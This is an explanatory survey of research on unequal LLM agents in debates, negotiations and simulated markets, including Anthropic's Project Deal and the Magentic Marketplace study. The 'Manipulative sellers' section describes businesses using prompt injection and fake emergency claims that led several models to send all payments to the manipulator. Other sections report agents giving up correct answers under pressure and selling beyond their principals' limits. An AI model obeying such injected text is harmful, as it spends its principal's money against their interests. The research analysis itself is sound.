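When models discuss a question as equals, each can persuade the others and be persuaded by them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent answered a question. Then, in each of two rounds, it read the others' answers and reasoning and could revise its own answer. The table compares the majority vote on the initial answers with the majority vote after the discussion.

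| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

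Mistral, which scored only 34% on general knowledge alone, lowered the results even in a group with two stronger agents. If both copies of GPT-4o-mini start with the right answer, the group can get it wrong only if at least one of them changes its answer. Most of the changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance, and discussion with Llama sometimes helped. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2% on the three tests, better than any of these mixed groups after discussion.

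Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, which suggests they were responding to disagreement as well as to the arguments. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The instruction did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they became more frequent.

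Those models are old and small, but Carro and colleagues saw similar behaviour in panels of newer judge models that read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time, although it had been less confident.

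The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. Judges in the minority abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy was low because the researchers had instructed about half the judges to hold false beliefs. The improvement seems to contradict the poor results of the mixed groups with Mistral. The results probably differed because the five models were of similar ability, each answering about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly without such instructions, so the panels gained different perspectives without adding a much weaker member.

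The decision rule also affected accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer.

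## Marketplace experiments with many agents

In most of the bargaining experiments so far, the researchers decided who would negotiate with whom. In a market, an agent has to find its own partner and can leave one that offers poor terms. Choosing partners gives a capable agent more ways to gain but also gives a weaker one some protection.

Suppose a seller wants at least $20 for a lamp, and two buyers would pay up to $30 and $45. A seller who meets only the $45 buyer might be talked down to $21. If both buyers bid, the $45 buyer has to pay at least $30 to win, however badly the seller haggles. But the seller's agent might also accept $25 from the $30 buyer, who answered first, and never hear from the other. Both parties to that deal gain, so a two-party test would count it as a success. Yet it creates $15 less surplus than a sale to the $45 buyer, who valued the lamp more.

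*CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulates a coffee supply chain where every seller faces at most two buyers, supports the idea that competition protects weaker agents. The models differed mainly in pricing tactics, such as bidding far below the asking price to push farmers' prices down. The researchers expect these tactics to achieve less in a market with many competing firms. Tests between two agents may therefore overstate what a weaker agent would lose in a crowded market.

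That protection depends on agents using competition well, and they may do so less effectively than people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested double auctions, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. In theory, prices should settle at an equilibrium where buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Markets of language model agents converged on it less well than markets of people did.

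### An office market with unequal agents

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude models trade their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

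Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods.

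Because the same people offered the same goods with the same instructions in every market, Anthropic could compare how each person or item did with the two models. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. The ranges are approximate and were calculated from the estimates and p-values.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
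|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Price received as seller, same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price paid as buyer, same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

Two extra deals is a large difference, since the average participant took part in about 5.4 deals in the market that counted. The price differences are small in dollars but amount to more than a fifth of the median price of $12, or about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. The differences are almost the same for buyers and sellers, which fits Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where the choice of buying agent mattered almost as much as the choice of selling agent.

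A simpler comparison used the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, with an Opus seller in one and a Haiku seller in the other. The Opus sellers got $3.64 more per item on average (p = 0.011). The $2.68 estimate in the table is lower partly because it also accounts for the buyer's model.

In one sale where Opus represented both sides, the buyer's agent advertised for any kind of bike and said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike that needed repairs, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled at $65. When Haiku represented the seller, the same buyer paid $38 for the same bike. Opus also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65, which could not happen in a two-party test. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and came down to $35. But Anthropic chose both cases as illustrations, and their price differences of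 $27 and $30 are about ten times the average.

Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model. The two averages cover different goods, so part of the gap may be because Haiku agents bought more expensive things.

### How far random assignment goes

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents decided which deals to make. Suppose one person would pay $15 for a chair and another would pay $30. An Opus seller finds the second buyer and gets $25, while a Haiku seller finds only the first and gets $13. The $12 difference comes from finding a better buyer rather than from haggling better. The person the agent represents benefits either way, but the price estimates do not separate the two skills. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate the model's effect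 if Opus agents found better opportunities.

Some of the extra deals for Opus users probably came at the expense of Haiku users, so upgrading everyone might not give each person two more deals. If an Opus agent buys a guitar that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the gap between their users grows but total trade does not. The four markets produced 782 completed sales, with 186 in the market that counted and an average of about 199 in the other three, two of which included Haiku agents. These totals give no sign that weaker agents reduced trade overall, although four markets are too few to rule it out.

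The participants were also unusual in that they were volunteers from an AI company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues. One asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted to seem nice. Strangers with more at stake might exploit weak agents more aggressively, but they might also set stricter limits for their own agents, which would reduce their losses. Both models came from one provider, so the experiment provides little evidence about gaps between different companies' products.

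Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference.

### Whether people notice a worse agent

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

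Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If participants were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the survey was too small to show that they couldn't. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of people really preferred the results from Opus, a survey of this size would reach that number only about half the time. Another weakness is that, on the fairness scale, a deal that seems unfair to one party can cancel out a deal that seems unfair to the other.

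Some participants may have noticed the difference and not cared. Saving $2.45 matters little to someone who mainly wants a particular book. An extra deal does not always help either, since one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

However, the participants had a better chance of noticing than most people would, because they could compare the results of all four markets. Someone who sells a bike through a single agent sees only the $38 and never learns that another agent could have got $65, so a poor result may look like an ordinary price.

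Experts can also defer to an agent on decisions they are supposed to make themselves. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Had they ignored the agent, they would have chosen it about half the time at most. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so deferring was not necessarily a mistake, but the result suggests that having a principal approve each deal would not reliably correct a weak agent's judgement.

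### Trading books with little information

As the duplicate snowboard suggests, an agent may not know what its principal wants, and better haggling cannot solve that problem. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined this in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

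Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how well the agent could predict the ranking. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as the participant 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it still leaves many chances to make the wrong trade. Suppose a participant prefers a history book to a crime novel and the agent believes the opposite. The agent may trade the history book for the novel and count the swap as a gain. By the participant's preferences this is a limit violation, but the agent has no way to detect it.

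Swaps can also fail when agents know exactly what their principals want. Suppose Ana has a cookbook and wants a biography, Ben has the biography and wants a thriller, and Carla has the thriller and wants the cookbook. No two of them can swap and both get what they want, but a three-way trade would satisfy everyone. An agent that deals with one partner at a time may miss the three-way trade, or may have to accept a book its principal doesn't want and then trade it again.

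According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals. This limits how much a more capable agent can add by bargaining better. It could still help by asking better questions in the interview or inferring more from the answers.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, giving far more repetitions than the four markets of Project Deal. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both experiments had this result, though both involved Anthropic's staff and Claude agents.

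### Choosing among many sellers

Participants in both office markets were colleagues, and no one was trying to trick the agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents had to find a suitable business among many, and some businesses tried to manipulate the agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one setting and building contractors in the other.

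A customer might ask for tacos from a restaurant with live music. The agent searched for restaurants, sent them questions, received offers and paid for one. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase with this formula:

Customer's gain = value × fit − price

The value was twice the average price of the requested items. Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. For example, if a customer wants a meal at a restaurant with live music and the meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40. A suitable restaurant that charges $18 gives a gain of $22, while a $15 meal at a restaurant without live music gives a loss of $15. An agent that looked only for the lowest price could therefore leave the customer worse off than if it had bought nothing.

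When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. With a more realistic keyword search, the commercial models did worse, but still better than choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes without knowing its amenities. Some small open models nearly matched the commercial ones when the search was perfect but fell behind when they had to search for themselves, so a capability gap that is barely visible when agents are given good options can widen when they have to find them.

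Model size did not reliably predict performance here either. Qwen3-14B did poorly under both kinds of search, while the newer Qwen3-4B did much better with fewer than a third of the parameters. The larger model sometimes stopped before paying, criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out, or made too many purchases without any criteria for choosing.

Customers usually did worse with more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, their total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Each drop is relative to the same model's gain with 3 search results, so GPT-4o's smaller drop does not mean it was the best buyer. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

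Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers could arrive first. The order mattered because every model strongly favoured the first offer it received and rarely chose the third. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first offer in some conditions.

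An agent that accepts the first offer harms its principal only when a better one arrives later, as with the lamp seller who settles for $25. Competition cannot protect a principal whose agent doesn't wait for competing offers, and this was true of both strong and weak models. Accepting the first offer also gives businesses a reason to invest in answering quickly instead of lowering prices.

### Manipulative sellers

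Models differed much more in how they handled manipulation. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add false claims to their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other businesses used prompt injection to try to get agents to choose them. In the strongest version, the business announced an emergency and claimed the FBI was investigating its competitors for fraud.

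Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most of them, though the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B to send all payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the last two. A few sentences in a business's description were enough to exploit these agents, without any skilful bargaining.

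Qwen3-14B sent little money to manipulative businesses, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. An agent can seem resistant to manipulation because it is too weak to respond to it, as with the smallest judge in the appeal-court experiment.

Bansal and colleagues compared markets run on different models, so their results show how well each model served its customers, but not what happens when customers with strong and weak agents compete in the same market, as in Project Deal.

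### Gains that build up over time

In a market with many rounds, a small advantage can grow because agents can reinvest their profits. For example, an agent that starts with $100 and earns 10% per round has about $177 after six rounds, while one that earns 2% has about $113. *Market-Bench* (2026) had 20 agents manage stock and compete for sales over six time steps. A few consistently increased their capital, while most struggled to break even. The experiment used only one market configuration, so a different balance of supply and demand might spread the gains more evenly.

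Equally capable agents can earn unequal profits. In *CoffeeBench*, one of the two coffee roasters earned somewhat more than the other even when both ran on the same model with the same settings. *CoffeeBench* therefore tested every model in the same position, so that this advantage would not affect comparisons between models.

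## Experiments on protecting the weaker agent

A principal who cannot get a better model can add safeguards to a weak one. A good safeguard has to work against stronger, unfamiliar opponents, and its benefits have to outweigh any deals the agent loses because of it. Few experiments test both. Training has the best evidence of working against such opponents, although one form of it made a selling agent lose about half its deals.

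### Blocking deals beyond the limit

The simplest safeguard is a program that checks each offer before the agent accepts it. The program calculates what the deal would be worth to the principal and blocks it if the result is a loss. The opponent's arguments cannot affect this check because it uses only the numbers.

Telling the model to make the same calculation is less reliable. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was told to do this but still sometimes sold to o3 at a loss when no price could suit both sides. A program applying the same rule would have stopped all these sales without blocking any worthwhile deals.

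Blocking can be costly when a good deal exists. In the supply-chain game, a program would have saved one buyer from a $239 loss, but the two sides would have lost a joint surplus of $961 unless they then agreed on a lower payment. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends that firms using baseline models have automatic profit checks on both sides. Liang and Xu left such checks out of their experiment to see how the models behaved unaided, so they could not measure how often agents would recover from a blocked deal.

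A limit check also doesn't stop the agent from accepting a poor share of the surplus. If a buyer will pay up to $160 and the seller's cost is $100, a price of $159 passes the check and leaves the buyer with $1 of the $60 surplus. The principal could set a lower ceiling, but the agent would then lose deals with sellers whose costs are above it. Suppose sellers' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $160, and a strong seller always pushes the agent up to its ceiling.

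| Ceiling | Worthwhile deals closed | Buyer's gain per deal | Average gain, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| $145 | 75% | $15 | $11.25 |
| $130 | 50% | $30 | $15 |
| $115 | 25% | $45 | $11.25 |

In this example, the best ceiling gives up half the deals. An agent that could bargain well would not need to make that sacrifice.

### Separating prices from language

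A program can also choose the offers while the model writes the messages around them. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia et al., 2024) introduced this approach, which raised the deal rate of its buying agents from 27% to 89%. Those models are now old, but a fixed rule can still beat a weak model. In *TERMS-Bench*, a rule that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with each offer earned about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

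An opponent can learn a fixed rule and exploit it. A buyer that has a limit of $160, opens at $100 and follows the 30% rule will offer about $150 after five concessions, whatever the seller does. A capable seller that recognises the pattern only has to wait. The opponent in *TERMS-Bench* was a program that did not learn, so it could not exploit the rule this way.

Liang and Xu tested the reverse arrangement, in which the models chose the numbers but could not send messages. This would protect a weaker agent if the stronger one gained its advantage by talking. They repeated their 2,160 main negotiations without messages, again pairing each model with a copy of itself. The buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini and also rose with GPT-4o-mini. It fell with Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro, and did not change detectably with the other five models.

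Removing language also lowered the deal rate from 98.9% to 96.4% and the share of the possible surplus that agents obtained from 95.4% to 92.8%. For baseline models, which most need protection, that share fell from 91.0% to 87.7%. Because both sides ran on the same model, these results do not show whether a weak agent does better against a strong one without language. A strong agent could still open with an extreme price, which requires no words.

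### Setting the agent's patience

A principal can also tell its agent to bargain as if delay reduced its payoff more or less than it really does. Liang and Xu gave one side a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other at 0.9. Both agents knew both values. Liang and Xu then calculated what the principal would have earned at its true discount factor. The table shows which instruction earned the most on average with each of the nine models.

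| Principal's true discount factor | Role | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0.9 for all nine models |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 0.9 for four models, a lower value for five |
| 0.7 | Seller | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

The results for sellers fit Rubinstein's theory, in which more patience brings a larger share, but several buyers did better when they seemed less patient than their principals. When the true discount factor was 0.9, instructing the buyer to use 0.7 raised the average payoff by about $278 for GPT-4o-mini and $234 for GPT-5-mini. These figures probably overstate what a principal could expect, because the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results.

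Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the experiment's settings could explain, but this was only about 14% of all the variation. The best setting also depended on the model and the role, so a principal would have to test its own agent first. Each model again negotiated with a copy of itself, so a setting that worked here might fail against a stronger opponent, especially one that did not treat the announced value as true.

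### Training small models to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues tried to bring two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, up to the level of leading ones. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Each model played each scenario eight times, and the training made the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely.

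The researchers tested each version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. Each test covered 400 scenarios in which a worthwhile deal was possible and 400 in which none was.

| Result | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model's surplus share as buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
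| 8B model's surplus share as buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B model's deal rate as seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B model's deal rate as seller | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B model's sales at a loss, when no good deal existed | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B model's sales at a loss, when no good deal existed | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation raised the surplus share by 15 to 40 percentage points for both models, in both roles and against both opponents. The 8B model gained most clearly as a buyer, because it also closed more deals. Against o3-mini, a stronger opponent it had not faced before, its deal rate rose from 57.0% to 69.5%, and its surplus share multiplied by its deal rate rose from about 6% to about 25%. The improvement was largest on the cheapest goods, where its share rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

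The 14B model was already a competent seller before training, and imitation seems to have made it worse overall. After training, it reached a deal with GPT-4.1 in 49.3% of negotiations, and its share of the surplus in those deals was no higher than 68% in any price range. It therefore obtained at most about 34% of the available surplus, compared with about 38% before training. A principal that looked only at the terms of completed deals would have judged the training a success.

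Reinforcement learning then undid most of the effects of imitation. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which the training tried to maximise:

Reward = 0.5 × valid commands + 0.5 × commands that ran + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The surplus-share part is 0 if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a loss. If a seller with a cost of $100 meets a buyer who will pay no more than $90, the seller scores 0 on surplus whether it walks away or sells at $85. The consistency part does not separate the two choices either. It penalises an agent for accepting a worse offer than one it has already rejected, or for proposing worse terms than the other side has already rejected, but it does not take the agent's limit into account. The training therefore gave no reason to prefer walking away, and the 8B model went back to selling at a loss.

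The researchers also blame the reward for the smaller shares, because an agent can earn some reward for surplus by closing a deal but never by walking away. This explanation fits the 14B seller, which obtained about 40% of the available surplus from GPT-4.1 by closing nearly every deal. It fits the 8B buyer less well. After imitation, that buyer obtained about 28% of the available surplus from GPT-4.1, but after reinforcement learning it could not have obtained more than 20.4% even by closing every deal. A reward for surplus should have discouraged that change, so the training probably had another fault.

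Bergemann and colleagues propose directly penalizing deals beyond the limit and training against a wider range of opponents. The 30-billion-parameter model that outperformed GPT-5.4 shows that reinforcement learning can work for bargaining, even against stronger and unfamiliar opponents.

### Training models to resist persuasion

For each of six models, Huang and colleagues collected 500 cases in which the model had abandoned a right answer under persuasion. They used 400 to train the model to identify the persuasive tactic and keep its answer, and the other 100 for testing. They also tried instructing each model, without this training, to keep correct answers when it met persuasive arguments. The table shows how often the arguments failed to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

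| Model | No defence | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

A one-sentence instruction gave Mistral-7B most of the improvement that training did, and it helped both Llama models much more than training did. The weakest models were still easy to mislead with either defence. When the models also had to state their confidence, the instruction protected Mistral-7B better than training did (71.1% versus 51.2%). Training under those conditions also left Mistral-7B answering only 79.1% of questions correctly before any persuasion began.

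The differences between models may partly reflect their training, since the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the open models with a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. GPT-4o wrote the persuasive arguments throughout, so the tests do not show whether the training would protect a model from an unfamiliar persuader.

This training also did not teach the models when they should change their minds. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had addressed this problem in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) by training models on conversations in which the right response was sometimes to hold firm and sometimes to give way. When a stronger and a weaker model then discussed a question, the stronger one raised the weaker one's accuracy more consistently, and the order in which they spoke mattered less.

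### Planning software

The planning software in PieArena, by Zhu and colleagues, adds two private steps before each message. In the first, the model lists the offers so far and infers what the other side wants and will refuse. In the second, it uses that list to set a goal and tactics for the next message. The table shows results from the job-offer case, with 20 negotiations between each model and a copy of itself. The joint totals are percentages of the maximum and cover only runs with a verified agreement.

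| Model | Joint total, plain | Joint total, with software | Verified agreements, plain | Verified agreements, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 20 | 12 |
| o4-mini-high | 78.0% | 86.0% | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 19 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 18 | 16 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 81.4% | 89.1% | 16 | 16 |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% | 20 | 18 |
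| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 19 | 19 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that models that started with lower totals improved most. But with the software, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached far fewer agreements. If runs without an agreement count as zero, its joint total fell from 75% to 52%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 76% to 90%.

When different models competed against each other, some of the weaker ones did better with the software. In the cases with several issues, ERNIE-4.5's average share rose from 42% to 53% and Grok-3-mini's from 45% to 53%. Other models' shares fell, including that of o4-mini-high, which already ranked last and dropped from 37% to 31%. In the cases where only price was negotiated, ERNIE-4.5 ranked last with or without the software.

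In these contests, either both sides had the software or neither did. ERNIE-4.5's average therefore rose against opponents that also had the software, but it did not close the gap with GPT-5, the strongest of them. The study's skill estimates put ERNIE-4.5's expected share against GPT-5 in the cases with several issues at 45% without the software and 43% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The weaker side might gain more if it alone had the software, but the experiment did not test this.

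The extra text also seems to have overloaded some models. In the cases with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were correct 80% of the time without the software and 57% with it. GPT-4.1 kept to its limits in 97% of these cases without the software and 90% with it, which would have made an outside check more necessary.

### Simulating the opponent

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Xiangyu Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents simulate each move before making it. The agent drafts five strategies and writes an offer and message for each. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation for each draft, with the opponent played by a second model that has read the earlier negotiations with that opponent. The agent sends the draft with the best simulated result.

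The researchers tested the method in repeated sales and resource swaps against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how much the method raised each model's average reward. The two games use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Sale, as buyer | Sale, as seller | Swap, moving first | Swap, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +30.7 | +1.9 |
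| Qwen3 | +10.0 | +18.5 | +9.0 | +29.7 |
| Llama-3.3 | +4.8 | +14.7 | +13.3 | +6.1 |

A failed negotiation earned nothing, so these gains already account for lost deals. Qwen3 and Llama-3.3 gained more than Claude in the sales, but Claude gained most in the swaps when it moved first, so weaker models do not always benefit most. Letting a model think longer without simulation was less reliable, and it lowered Qwen3's reward when Qwen3 was the buyer and when it moved first in the swaps.

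The simulation's accuracy depends on how accurately it imitates the opponent. Liu and colleagues proved that the error in a plan's estimated reward is at most the sum of the imitation's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. For example, if the predicted probabilities of the opponent's replies are off by at most 4 percentage points at each of five turns, the estimate is off by at most 20% of the maximum reward. The imitation became more accurate as the history grew.

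The method is therefore better suited to a regular trading partner than to a stranger. In a first meeting there is no history to learn from, and the imitating model is instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent when it is unsure. Over many negotiations, this optimism encourages the agent to try ambitious offers and learn from the replies, but in a single sale it could lead a weak agent to expect concessions that a strong opponent will not make.

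There is some evidence that a weaker model can predict a stronger one. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played each other, the method still outperformed the alternatives even though the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the imitating.

### Controlling what the other side knows

A buying agent needs to know its principal's price limit, but a seller that learns the limit can aim for that price. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied how much agents knew about one another in three kinds of market. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values. The middle level added a hint, such as how the other side ranked its goods, and the highest revealed every exact value. They tested ten recent models, with copies of the same model in every role.

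Full disclosure did the most damage in the double auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next pair, and stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price. The table shows the percentage of possible gains the agents obtained.

| Model | Rankings only | All exact values |
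|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40. If they know little about each other, the buyer might bid $65 and the seller ask $55, and they would trade at the midpoint of $60. If each knows the other's value, the buyer may bid $45 and the seller ask $75, because each expects the other to give way. There is no second round, so they don't trade and lose the $40 they could have gained between them.

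Full disclosure helped some models and hurt others in a different market, where two agents swapped resources. Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 72.1% of the possible gains when it knew only the other side's rankings and 85.6% when it knew the exact values. GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with full disclosure. Several models made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. Agents that struggle to find good trades may need the extra detail, while those that already find them may use it to demand more.

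In bargaining over a single price, Erdogan and colleagues used a score that is 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal:

Score = 4 × buyer's surplus share × seller's surplus share

A 60–40 split scores 0.96 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. With up to six messages, replacing a hint that a deal was possible with full disclosure lowered Grok 4.7's average score from 0.71 to 0.17 but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83.

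In these comparisons, both sides had the same kind of information and used the same model. A different danger for a weaker agent is that it will reveal its own limit, as some buyers did in the consumer-goods tournament, while the stronger agent keeps its limit secret. A principal could prevent this by storing the limit only in the program that checks deals and giving the agent a lower target price, although the agent might then walk away from some deals that the principal would have accepted.

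## What unequal agents mean for markets

Companies already let software negotiate deals involving real money. Walmart uses Pactum's system to agree on terms with suppliers, and sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, can have an AI agent haggle with buyers for them. CarEdge has a service for car buyers that compares dealers' offers and negotiates with the dealers, as Kern describes in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (2026).

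Payment companies are preparing for more purchases by agents. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists new tools from Mastercard, Visa and PayPal that let agents pay for goods, and a digital wallet from the start-up PayOS that lets users cap what an agent spends. Such a cap prevents an agent from spending beyond the limit, but not from accepting a poor price below it.

No one seems to have published field data that compare principals who have stronger agents with those who have weaker ones. Pactum's system, for example, negotiates with suppliers' staff, not with rival agents. Project Deal comes closest because its participants traded real goods, but they all worked for one company. Predictions about whole markets therefore rest on experiments and argument.

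### How gaps could deepen inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) examines how differences in access to agents, and in their quality and number, could lead to unequal power and outcomes. Its starting point is that more capable models usually cost more per token and harder tasks use more tokens, so providers can sell better planning and reliability as a premium tier.

Many earlier technologies also cost money, but Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from them in two ways. First, agents compete directly, so one principal's gain in a negotiation can come straight from the other. A family with a slow computer, by contrast, does not lose money to a neighbour with a fast one. Second, a principal who can afford many agents can direct them like a workforce. One agent might ask three builders for a quote, while a hundred agents might ask every builder in the region. The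 returns from adding agents can diminish sharply when the agents are too alike.

Small advantages may grow, because a large firm can use data from its transactions to improve its agents, which attract more customers and generate more data. People with few other resources may also rely on agents the most, which would make them more vulnerable to a low-quality agent or an interrupted service.

The argument is stronger if the people who lose do not notice, because they then have no reason to switch. Anthropic concluded from Project Deal that they do not notice, although its survey was too small to establish this.

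### What a 2% disadvantage costs

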